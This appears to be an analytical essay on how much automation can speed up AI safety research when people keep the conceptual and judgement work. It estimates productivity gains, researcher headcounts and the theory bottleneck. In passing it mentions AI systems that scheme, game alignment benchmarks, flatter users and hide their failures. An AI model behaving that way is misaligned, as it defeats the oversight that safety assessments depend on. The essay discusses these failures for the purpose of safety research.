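*H* is the amount of human work and *A* the amount of automated work, each as a multiple of its level before automation. As σ approaches 0, the two must be combined in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, the formula becomes *H*^*h* × *A*^(1−*h*), and enough automated work can make up for any shortage of human work.

Suppose people can move freely between the steps and divide their time in the best way. If the automated steps go *s* times as fast, the project as a whole speeds up by

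[*h* + (1 − *h*)·*s*^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law again. When σ is below 1 and *s* grows without limit, the term containing *s* disappears, and the speed-up approaches *h*^(−1/(1−σ)). For the example, with *h* = 0.3, the results are:

| σ | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | Automated work unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 11 |
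| 1 | 5.0 | 25 | no limit |

When automated work speeds up tenfold, σ makes a modest difference to the overall speed-up. With unlimited automated work, the overall speed-up ranges from about threefold to unlimited, depending almost entirely on σ. A rough guess at σ is enough for a team planning next year's projects, but not for someone asking whether people could keep up with AI that improves for many years.

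The limit, shown in the last column of the table, is the product of two gains. First, people stop coding and spend all 100 hours on the human steps, which gives 3.3 times as much human work. Second, unlimited experiments can make each hour of that work more productive, by a factor of 1 (no gain) at σ = 0, about 1.5 at σ = 0.25 and 3.3 at σ = 0.5.

The first gain depends on whether the people who used to code can do the human steps well. If engineers write the code and only one busy senior researcher can make the judgements, automating the engineers' work frees nobody who can help that researcher, so only the second gain remains. If the proportions are also fixed, even perfect automation does not increase the team's yearly output, although it saves salaries and each study finishes sooner once the researcher gets to it. Before buying more automation, the head of such a team should therefore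 find out how many of the engineers could learn to choose questions and interpret results.

### Evidence from the wider economy

Nobody appears to have estimated σ for safety research. The most developed evidence concerns whole economies, and the fullest recent treatment is Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

In Jones and Tonetti's model, production consists of many tasks that either a person or a machine can do. A firm gives a task to a machine once that becomes cheaper. A machine can fully substitute for a person within a task, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ = 0.3). Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks "weak links" because output stays finite even with an infinite amount of the other tasks. They derive the same expression, *h*^(−1/(1−σ)), for how much more productive people become when they concentrate on the tasks machines have not taken.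 At σ = 0.3, it gives a limit of 5.6 for the 100-hour study.

They offer two kinds of evidence for a low σ. The first is a large literature on how easily capital replaces labour. An analysis pooling many estimates puts the average at 0.3, and newer papers find between 0.4 and 0.7. Those figures include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines, so σ between tasks should be lower. The second is the share of US business income that goes to computers. It rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would presumably have kept growing.

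The historical part of the paper covers US private business from 1950 to 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, and the share of automated tasks rose from about a third to 81%. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in productivity would have been lost. In the terms of the 100-hour study, reducing *h* mattered far more than increasing *s*, but the proposal for safety research deliberately stops reducing *h* at some point.

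These historical figures are less certain than they look, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated in which decade, a step they call "heroic". If automation actually went half as fast as estimated, the lower bound on the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The general point about weak links doesn't depend on these estimates, because it follows from σ being below 1.

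Jones and Tonetti simulate a future economy in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. In one version, AI continues the pattern of past automation. Annual growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend (19% in an earlier draft). In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040 (Jones raised the 2040 figure to 13% in slides from May 2026). Incomes in this version become infinite before 2060, at which point the model no longer makes sense.

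Both simulations have a variant in which people keep a few percent of the tasks forever. Growth still accelerates for a long time, and in the slower simulation the difference isn't visible for 75 years. But growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks, which the model sets at 0.5% a year. The proposal would put safety research in this position by choice. In the 100-hour study, people keep far more than a few percent of the work, so their work would limit growth much sooner.

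The paper's headline numbers do not carry over directly to a research team. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that, in the published version of Jones's argument, GDP would rise by just 19% if AI supplied half of all inputs without limit. That result implies a σ of about 0.2. The calculation also assumes that workers stay where they are, so it counts only the second of the two gains described above. At σ = 0.3, the same method would give the 100-hour study a speed-up of 1.7, compared with 5.6 if the researcher moves the freed hours to the human steps.

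### Critics of the weak-links argument

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) responds to the earlier draft of the paper. Coey objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real inventors have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding everything else up. The model also does not separately include AI that improves AI, or digital workers who would add to the slow-growing supply of human labour. It assumes that either a person or a machine does each task, which leaves out tools that make people better at the scarce tasks. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is vastly easier than building the models.

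The points about inventors and tools are the useful ones for safety research. People can still decide whether a measure tracks the right thing while AI collects counterexamples and drafts competing interpretations. If that halves the time people need, *h* falls from 0.3 to 0.15 of the original project, and with fixed proportions the limit doubles to 6.7. Digital workers who make the judgements themselves would raise the limit much further, but the work would no longer be human-led.

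The blog Bayesian Investor disputes the assumed pace instead. It argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and that machines will beat people at whatever tasks growth requires by about 2030. On that view, the economy grows at 30% a year or more by 2040, and the remaining limits are things like energy. This may be right about the economy, but a programme that reserves tasks for people as a matter of policy will have human weak links however capable AI becomes, so σ will still matter for it. The criticism does apply to competing companies without such a policy, which can remove their human weak links.

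Economists seem to be divided over the same question. In the survey reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), the experts' forecasts differed mainly because they expected different economic effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress.

### Anthropic's fourfold gain

AI companies are a closer comparison than the economy. Their researchers do much the same work as safety researchers and already leave most coding to AI. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026.

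In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a document that describes the model's tests and risks) that technical staff estimated the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Assuming the mix of research tasks stayed the same, a gain that large would be possible only if the steps AI doesn't speed up had originally taken less than a quarter of everyone's time.

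Anthropic estimated that overall AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, rather than four, because ideas have to be tested at scale, which takes computing power as well as people. It estimated that exceeding a factor of two would take about ten times the productivity gain it had seen. It had also followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

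Ryan Greenblatt doubts the fourfold figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. His main complaint is that nobody outside the company knows what the staff were asked. Strictly read, the figure would mean that AI helps as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. His low-confidence guess for the speedup in this sense is about 1.55. Other readings of "productivity" give higher numbers for the same situation. For example, this week's work might take four times as long without AI, even though people would have chosen different work if they didn't have it.

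Anthropic later described a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, possibly the same survey, in which the median answer was also around four. The question concerned output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which addresses part of Greenblatt's worry. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

One general reason to distrust such answers is that they vary widely. When Anthropic surveyed 16 people about the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated gains ran from 30% to 700%, according to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. People may also think of the tasks that AI has just made quick and forget the ones that now hold them up. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked a wider group how much AI had raised the value of their work. The answers came to about 1.3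 times for March 2025 and twice for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remembered its earlier experiment, in which software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Greenblatt also disputes how Anthropic gets from productivity to progress. He assumes that progress in AI research is proportional to

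(speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

which is the σ = 1 case, with labour and computing power as the two kinds of input. If labour speeds up fourfold and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to such research and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling it would take a labour speed-up of about 5.3, and certainly not 40. He is unsure of the exponents, and they matter. With 0.3 for labour the fourfold gain yields 1.3 times the progress, and with 0.7 it yields 2.1.

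His own estimate of 1.55 would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, a much smaller speedup than the survey suggested. That would mean that in spring 2026, progress at a laboratory with excellent coding agents was still limited mostly by its people and computers.

### Inferring the speed-up from the amount of code

In July 2026 METR published a note by Thomas Kwa that starts from code output rather than from how productive people say they feel. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. He then uses the constant-elasticity formula to work out what the eightfold increase implies.

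If *g* is the speed-up in coding and *U* is the researcher's overall speed-up, the amount of code should rise by a factor of *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1). Setting this factor to eight gives one possible pair of *g* and *U* for each σ. Recalculating Kwa's values from the formulas gives the same results. The last column below adds the limit *h*^(−1/(1−σ)) with *h* = 0.5, which is the largest speed-up researchers could get if coding were free and instant.

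| σ | Speed-up in coding (*g*) | Time still spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher (*U*) | Most that free coding could give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 | no limit |

The researcher's speed-up barely depends on σ. This is partly luck, because the sensitivity is zero when the amount of code rises by a factor of about 7.4 and is still small at a factor of eight. It is also because the amount of code people produce reflects both how much faster coding has become and how valuable extra code is. If coding gets much faster but extra code isn't worth much, people don't write as much of it, and if extra code is very valuable, they spend more time writing it.

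The eightfold rise is also evidence about σ. With fixed proportions, the amount of code could not have tripled, because researchers who could do only twice as much of everything else would want no more than twice as much code. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the economy, coding would have to be 114 times as fast and take up 3.5% of researchers' time. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. This would help the proposal by raising the limit for the 100-hour study from 5.6 to at least 11.

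But this conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. Kwa adjusts for this using METR's earlier experiment, in which developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though with a wide margin of error. The adjustment reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. At σ = 0.3, that requires only about a 20-fold coding speed-up, with 11% of time left for coding, which is high but no longer absurd. So the data are evidence against a very low σ but don't rule out the value that economists use.

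Kwa's estimate of the speed-up itself is more robust. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the result falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, and he settles on about 2.5. Adjusting for wordy code as well lowers it to around 2. Some of his colleagues disagree more strongly. Nate Rush, also of METR, thinks wordiness and nearly useless code together may leave only about 2.5 times as much real code. With σ = 1, the researcher's speed-up would then be 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess. But Kwa assumes that AI gives no help outside coding, and a small amount of such help would raise the estimates again.

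A figure between 1.5 and 3 seems most likely for the first half of 2026, and the formula gives about the same for a team with a human share of 0.3 to 0.5. A safety team could get a better estimate by tracking its hours, which would be one of the most useful measurements for judging how far automation can take its programme. In the 100-hour study with automated steps ten times as fast, the human steps should take up 81% of people's time if σ is 0, 58% if it is 0.5, and 30% if it is 1.

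### Whether many experiments can replace judgement

σ may be high in research because trying many ideas can partly make up for not knowing which to try. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, people with more computing power and faster experiments will advance quickly even if AI never develops good research taste. The August 2026 experiment on alignment failures fits this view, since the agents did just as well without a starting idea from an experienced researcher.

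An agent can make up for weaker judgement by trying more methods. Suppose a researcher with good judgement picks a method that succeeds one time in three, while an agent choosing almost at random succeeds one time in ten. If experiments come to need only a tenth of the resources, the agent can try ten methods with what the researcher used for one. The agent then has a 65% chance of at least one success, compared with the researcher's 33%.

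This assumes that the team can recognize a success. Suppose the measure is slightly faulty and passes one in ten bad methods. Then 17% of the researcher's passing methods are bad, compared with 47% of the agent's, because the agent tries many more bad methods for each good one. Somebody has to find out which of the passing methods work. A second, independent test helps a great deal, as the unseen benchmarks did in the August study. When no such test exists, people have to decide by argument, and the agent's experiments add to the human work they were supposed to replace.

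σ probably differs a lot between kinds of research. It may be near or above 1 where a trustworthy score exists, as in making a training program faster or lowering a well-measured rate of sycophancy. It is likely to be much lower in conceptual alignment research. Ten thousand experiments based on a mistaken definition of deception would not produce a good definition, although a surprising result might show someone that the definition is mistaken. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes a similar point about computers, which can invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

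The difference favours general AI research over safety research. Much capabilities research aims to raise scores that developers trust, so plentiful experiments can make up for a shortage of good judgement there. Experiments can do the same for the measured problems in safety research, but as those are solved, more of the remaining work is of the kind where experiments are a poor substitute for judgement. In a safety programme that starts with *h* = 0.3, the human share may therefore rise while σ falls, and the programme would need more people who can do the conceptual part well just to keep the same pace.

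## Estimating how much conceptual research people can do

An idea in alignment theory can take years to become testable. One example is debate, a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them.

### From first idea to testable claim

Irving's team based the argument for debate on complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A full justification of an answer may branch into more steps than anyone could read. But a debater who thinks the opponent is wrong can point to one disputed step, then to the disputed part of that step, and so on until the judge has only a small claim to check. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments could settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that theorists believe goes far beyond what a computer can solve quickly.

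Real debaters aren't perfect, and researchers took about two and a half years to work out how much this matters. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate each other at OpenAI, and in late 2020 they described the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains a mistake but doesn't know where the mistake is. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake either, so the judge has no step to reject.

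In 2023 Michael and colleagues tested debate on questions about a story that the judge couldn't read, again with people as the debaters. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate therefore had a measured benefit five years after it was proposed, although reading questions don't really test the problem found in 2020.

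In June 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, which proposes a fix for that problem. One AI breaks a claim into parts, and the other only has to assign a probability to each part, so it can resist a bad argument without locating the mistake. The guarantee holds only if the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

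Putting debate into practice is also slow. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) mentions Google DeepMind's work on it as a case where very strong teams with plenty of automation still make slow progress. The teams ran into problems that were hard to foresee, such as AI judges on a jury tending to make the same mistakes, and they needed new datasets and benchmarks before they could measure improvement.

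The seven years between the proposal of debate and its repair overstate how much thinking was involved. Few people worked on debate at any one time, and part of the delay came from waiting for language models that could argue well. Faster experiments would probably have produced the 2023 result sooner. They might have sped up the repair less, because it depended on someone realizing that a debater could give probabilities instead of looking for the mistake. Nobody in 2020 could have specified which experiments would suggest that idea.

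Other theoretical work is further from any test on an AI system. John Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025), an annual account of an independent research programme, concerns "natural abstraction", the idea that the physical world makes some summaries useful to any mind that has to predict it. In a box of gas, collisions quickly destroy all information about individual molecules, so any observer can predict the gas's later behaviour only from its energy, volume and number of molecules. If AI systems also rely on such summaries, people could look for them inside a neural network and use them to specify what the AI should aim for.

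Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell spent most of 2023 and 2024 on one concept within this programme, the "natural latent". Roughly, a natural latent is information that an observer could recover from many different parts of a system and that accounts for everything the parts have in common. In 2025 they were looking for the next step, and Wentworth wrote that they did not yet know what it would look like. A reader who had followed the early work replied that the theory generalizes from too few examples and doesn't look like much progress. On that evidence, about four person-years of full-time theoretical work can produce one concept whose value is still disputed.

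### How many people do this work

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed count of the field. He estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

McAleese listed organizations and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. He calls each final number an intuitive guess. The technical list has 67 active organizations with 604 full-time equivalents, including 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

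The count is probably too low. It misses people at large companies who work on safety only some of the time, and one reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another reader noticed that McAleese's updates keep raising his figures for earlier years, because he finds people who were already in the field then. If that continues, the true number of technical staff in 2025 is 50% to 100% higher than the count, or between 900 and 1,200.

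McAleese fits a growth rate of 21% a year to the number of technical staff and 24% to the number of technical organizations. At those rates, staff double every 3.6 years and organizations every 3.2 years. The fit assumes that each organization has always had its present size, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. The apparent fivefold rise in non-technical staff since 2022, by contrast, overstates growth. McAleese's growth rate for that group is about 30% a year, which would imply roughly 230 people in 2022, so the old count of 100 probably left out more than half of them.

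Nobody appears to have published a full count for 2026, but extending the 21% trend by a year gives about 730 technical staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated from AI companies' staffing that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests that the companies still have only hundreds of them.

Only a small part of the field does conceptual research as its main job. In McAleese's table, the active organizations in agent foundations (the theory of what agents, goals and optimization are) have a total of eight full-time equivalents. The Alignment Research Center, the only entry under theoretical research, has four. A 2025 review quoted in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* also names eight people in agent foundations, but as examples rather than a complete list.

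A wider definition includes other small groups that seem to do mostly theory, such as those working on cooperation between AI systems, value learning or ideas from other disciplines. Adding a tenth of everyone else accounts for theorists at the large laboratories and institutes, though that fraction is a guess.

| Who counts as a conceptual researcher | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Share of technical staff |
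|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations and theoretical research | 12 | 2% |
| The same, plus other small groups that lean towards theory | 40 | 7% |
| The same, plus a tenth of all other technical staff | 96 | 16% |

A reasonable working estimate is therefore 100 people worldwide, though 50 or 200 would not be surprising. This group has also not clearly grown with the rest of the field. The table lists ten agent foundations researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose programme closed in 2024, and eight who remain at other organizations.

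Many more people do some conceptual work as part of an experimental job, such as deciding what a test should measure. If 600 people spend 30% of their time on this, they do as much of it as 180 full-time staff. When AI takes over their coding, they could in principle spend the other 70% on conceptual work too. This would add far more capacity than a few years of normal growth, provided they are good at it.

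### The shortage of people who can train others

MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about what holds organizations back. The most common problem on the technical side was a lack of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so organizations often can't grow even when they have the money. They respond by hiring almost nobody who needs much training.

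The skill they found hardest to get was research taste, by which they meant the ability to find promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. Three-month fellowships are often too short to show who has it, because a fellow who works well under close supervision looks much like one who could work alone. MATS Research describes these results as impressions from interviews, not measurements.

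The interviews also suggest that automation makes the shortage worse. Juniors tend to accept poorly designed AI-written code that senior engineers would correct, and someone then has to rewrite the software. Organizations expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and most technical organizations expect people who can create a new research direction to become more valuable within two. But junior researchers have usually learned to choose good experiments by running other people's. If AI runs them all, programmes will need another way to teach judgement, and nobody seems to have tested one.

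Supervision limits how fast the number of senior researchers can grow. Suppose each senior researcher trains two people at a time for four years, and half of those trained can then lead research. If nobody leaves the field, the number of seniors doubles in four years. If only one trainee in four can lead research, doubling takes nearly seven years. The field as a whole is growing faster than even the better case, so the number of juniors per senior keeps rising.

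The estimate also depends on how many researchers there are to start with. In 2023 Wentworth thought that at most a few dozen people had more than a couple of years' experience on what he considers the hard central problems. Researchers who disagree about which problems are central would get a different number, but few would count hundreds.

### Whether more people would make the work faster

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues that adding people may not help much. He distinguishes parallel work, which many people can do at once, from serial work, where each step has to wait for the one before. In his example, aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

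In this example, 184 people could finish everything in 25 years, and 1,840 people would still need 25 years. Dividing 1,000 person-years by 184 people gives about five and a half years, which is far too low. Amdahl's law has the same structure, with faster machines in place of extra researchers.

Soares thinks the clearest example of parallel work is closely observing AI behaviour, because a large enough group can study many aspects of a model at once. His examples of serial work are developing theories of minds and optimization, and solving any problem where people still lack the right concepts. He thinks sciences often advance by building on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation knows enough to see the flaws and is young enough to replace those concepts. A field that has to repeat this process several times can't do so in five years, whatever its budget.

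Soares also says that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled researchers would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person capable of leading research starts in a new direction. He names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Wentworth and others, and thinks none of them would speed up the rest. Assistants and like-minded colleagues might make one such person twice as fast. Soares tried several ways of getting leading researchers to work in the same direction and failed, though he allows that someone else might succeed.

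The history of debate partly contradicts him. Christiano co-authored the 2018 proposal and helped find its main flaw, and Irving worked on the 2025 repair. But Barnes, the team that ran the 2023 test and Irving's later co-authors all improved someone else's idea. So the contributions of several research leaders can add up, at least once somebody has stated an idea precisely enough for others to attack it. They still had to work in sequence, since nobody could repair the flaw before someone had found it.

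Researchers who never help each other can still shorten the wait by pursuing different directions, because some directions are quicker than others. Soares accepts this but expects the gain to be small. Suppose a direction takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. One direction alone takes 30 years on average, the quickest of four takes 18, and the quickest of nine takes 14, so each extra direction helps less than the one before.

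Pursuing more directions also makes it more likely that at least one works. As with an agent that tries ten methods, ten independent directions with a one in ten chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success. For a funder, the higher chance of success is probably a better reason than speed to support more theorists. It favours people with their own ideas over assistants for existing projects. As with the agent's methods, the benefit depends on recognizing the success.

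McAleese is more hopeful. About 3,000 researchers worked on the Human Genome Project, and similar numbers work at the CERN physics laboratory, according to figures from ChatGPT with web search. He therefore thinks a few thousand focused people can solve a major technical problem. But researchers on these projects knew fairly well what they had to build or measure. McAleese's own counterexample is the law of gravitation, which one person discovered, and 3,000 people probably wouldn't have found it 3,000 times as fast.

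### What tools add while people still lead

Faster thinking can shorten serial work even if extra people can't. In 2023, Wentworth thought AI tools could plausibly double research productivity in alignment theory, with a five- to tenfold increase as an optimistic estimate. He didn't expect more because people still do most of the important thinking when AI is a tool rather than an automated researcher.

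He meant productivity on the steps that slow the research down. For him, coding an experiment takes hours or days, while working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks or months. If the thinking takes 20 working days and the coding takes one, a perfect coding tool would make the whole project 5% faster. He had similar doubts about theorem provers, which can show that a definition fails to give the result he wants but not how close it came. He would first build tools that display what expert researchers keep track of in their heads, such as the example they picture while working through an equation.

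Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment, found much less benefit in practice. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, written in 2024 when Claude 3 was new, he reported that language models helped him with programming but produced "garbage" when he asked about safety theory. This puzzled him because both tasks turn an informal description into a formal one. He suspected that the models had seen far less mathematical philosophy than code. He also complained that they agreed with whatever he said and summarized it back to him.

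Demski acknowledges that the models may help him less with safety research than with programming because he is better at safety research, and the models help beginners more than experts. His account also doesn't contradict Wentworth's guess, since Demski was describing general chatbots and Wentworth was imagining tools built well for the purpose. Demski proposed building such tools by pairing engineers with safety researchers who have their own research to speed up. The tools would let researchers correct specific passages, and the model would retain the corrections.

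By 2026 the models had become much better at mathematics, but theorists still reported little help with new concepts. An answer in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, apparently written by Wentworth in March, says that Lorell tries to give work to a language model at least once a day. The models were most useful as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to a problem. Occasionally they completed a technically dense proof by combining a few such facts. On anything new they were almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding text that made no sense. Coding had become much faster. A later reply says that the newer Claude Fable and GPT Sol models were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was too early to judge the rest.

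Mathematicians describe a bigger change. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), some were doing in a day what used to take them weeks or months. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026) report that AI can develop rigorous proofs in the theory of machine learning from a high-level sketch. But the mathematician Pixton (2026) distinguishes getting results from understanding them. Writing in August, he said he thought 2026 was the first year that talking to a model helped his own understanding more than it hurt, and he still called the effect relatively small.

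Nearly all these reports predate the models that produced the October 2026 proofs, so any complaints about weak proofs are out of date. Alignment theorists have begun to use these models' ability to write proofs. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), an October post about agents whose present and future selves work against each other, says that its mathematics had substantial AI assistance. No theorist seems to have reported yet whether these models are also good at finding the right concept.

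Africa gives the most useful estimate for that part of the work. In March 2026, he expected AI to help with turning vague concerns into precise questions by about a factor of two, with no sudden improvement within 18 months. He says most of his team's research is stuck at this step, and three of its five agendas explicitly lack the right precise questions. He also warns that a new way of checking such questions could speed up this step with little warning.

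A simple example combines these estimates. Suppose a theorist spends 30% of the time on proofs and calculations and 70% deciding what to prove. If AI reduces the time for the first part to almost nothing and doesn't speed up the second, the theorist works 1.4 times as fast. If AI also doubles the speed of the second part, the theorist works 2.9 times as fast. The speedup in late 2026 is probably between these two figures, and nearer the lower one for people who are trying to form new concepts.

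Better measurements may come from benchmarks. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of conceptual reasoning. A related paper, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, describes a model trained to rate critiques of arguments. After training, its ratings of critiques it had not seen were closer to those of human experts, mostly because it got better at recognizing poor ones. That is enough to make it useful to a theorist, who could ask a model for fifty objections to an idea, have the judge discard the worst, and read the rest. This would save reading time, but the theorist would still have to recognize which objection matters.

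### How much conceptual research is needed

Whether a hundred or so theorists with such tools are enough depends on how much conceptual research is needed. Researchers disagree about this more than about anything else in the subject. Carlsmith has met people who think conceptual research is basically the only kind of alignment research that matters, and others who think it is basically irrelevant.

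He assumes that making superintelligence safe will eventually take a lot of conceptual research. But he is cautiously optimistic about an earlier goal, building an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He thinks this mainly requires a great deal of the experimental work that researchers already do, without any major advance that people could judge only by argument. Similarly, he says, people wouldn't necessarily have to do a lot of physics to build an AI that can do physics.

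Carlsmith thinks this first stage needs some conceptual work. People have to choose between projects and combine different kinds of evidence into an argument that the system is safe. He also accepts that a serious conceptual advance may be necessary.

Wentworth thinks theory has to come first, because engineering mostly works well in fields that already have a solid theoretical foundation, and trial and error rarely gets far unless theory has narrowed down what to try. If little time remains, he expects researchers to give some work to AI but to be limited by their own understanding, which they need to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. Soares also expects reliably aiming a very capable AI at a chosen goal to take a good deal of serial theoretical work.

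The history of engineering only partly supports Wentworth. People built working steam engines for about a century before Carnot founded the theory of heat engines in 1824. This worked because a bad engine failed visibly and its builders could make another. People have improved current alignment methods in much the same way, by fixing failures they could see. Carlsmith's view is therefore fairly convincing for AI systems whose failures are visible and survivable, but less so for systems that can hide their failures, which could include an AI that does research as well as the best experts.

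Africa identifies a more specific point of disagreement, which is how easily people can verify the argument for a system's safety. Carlsmith thinks several independent lines of evidence could make this reasonably easy. If he is right, people mostly have to collect and weigh experimental and formal results, and the field needs few people with exceptional strategic judgement. If he is wrong, perhaps because the argument for a superhuman system is too hard for people to follow, that judgement is essential.

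Carlsmith also hopes that AI will do much of the later conceptual research. If a programme reserved this research for people, its theorists would have to do it without that help, and Carlsmith expects it to be a lot of work.

A hundred theorists could probably handle the first stage as he describes it, since choosing projects and assembling evidence resembles what the field does now. For the whole task, Soares's made-up figures illustrate why the time each piece takes would be the limit, rather than the total amount of labor. If the number of theorists grows by 21% a year, they supply about 840 person-years in five years. Tools that double their speed would raise this to the equivalent of nearly 1,700, well above the 1,000 in his example. But the same tools would only cut each 25-year piece to twelve and a half years, and even a tool that made every theorist five times as fast would leave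 each piece taking five years.

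## Reviewing results and judging overall safety

Besides theory, people still have to decide what the automated results mean and whether the results together show that a system is safe. Automation makes this job bigger. A team that finishes ten experiments a year can discuss each one at length, but if agents finish ten a week, somebody still has to decide which results to believe and what they show together.

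*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the most careful account of how this can go wrong. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study whether the next generation is safe. At every step, the researchers produce an overall safety assessment, here an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the present agents are honest. They worry that the assessment could look convincing but be wrong, and they set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe, because people would then at least know they had failed.

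### Judgements that people tend to get wrong

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard for a good answer and on which human judgement is "systematically flawed". The lack of a standard is not always a problem by itself, since people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even though nobody can write down an exact rule for it. But when judgement is systematically flawed, people tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion may repeat the errors of the first.

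Their historical example is the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light needed to travel through. Belief in it was widespread despite a lack of evidence, and physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They corrected the mistake because experiments kept exposing it. Researchers are worse at correcting mistakes in fields where hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology. Alignment researchers may get no second chance after wrongly judging a powerful system safe.

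One of these unreliable judgements is inferring safety from indirect measures. Researchers can't put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network, and experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the real system. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether a model does well on alignment benchmarks only because its training taught it to game them.

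Checkable tasks also contain small judgements of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model. The agent decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the results. A programme that delegates red teaming as checkable work also delegates these decisions, unless people take back each one.

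### Why reviewers miss an AI's mistakes

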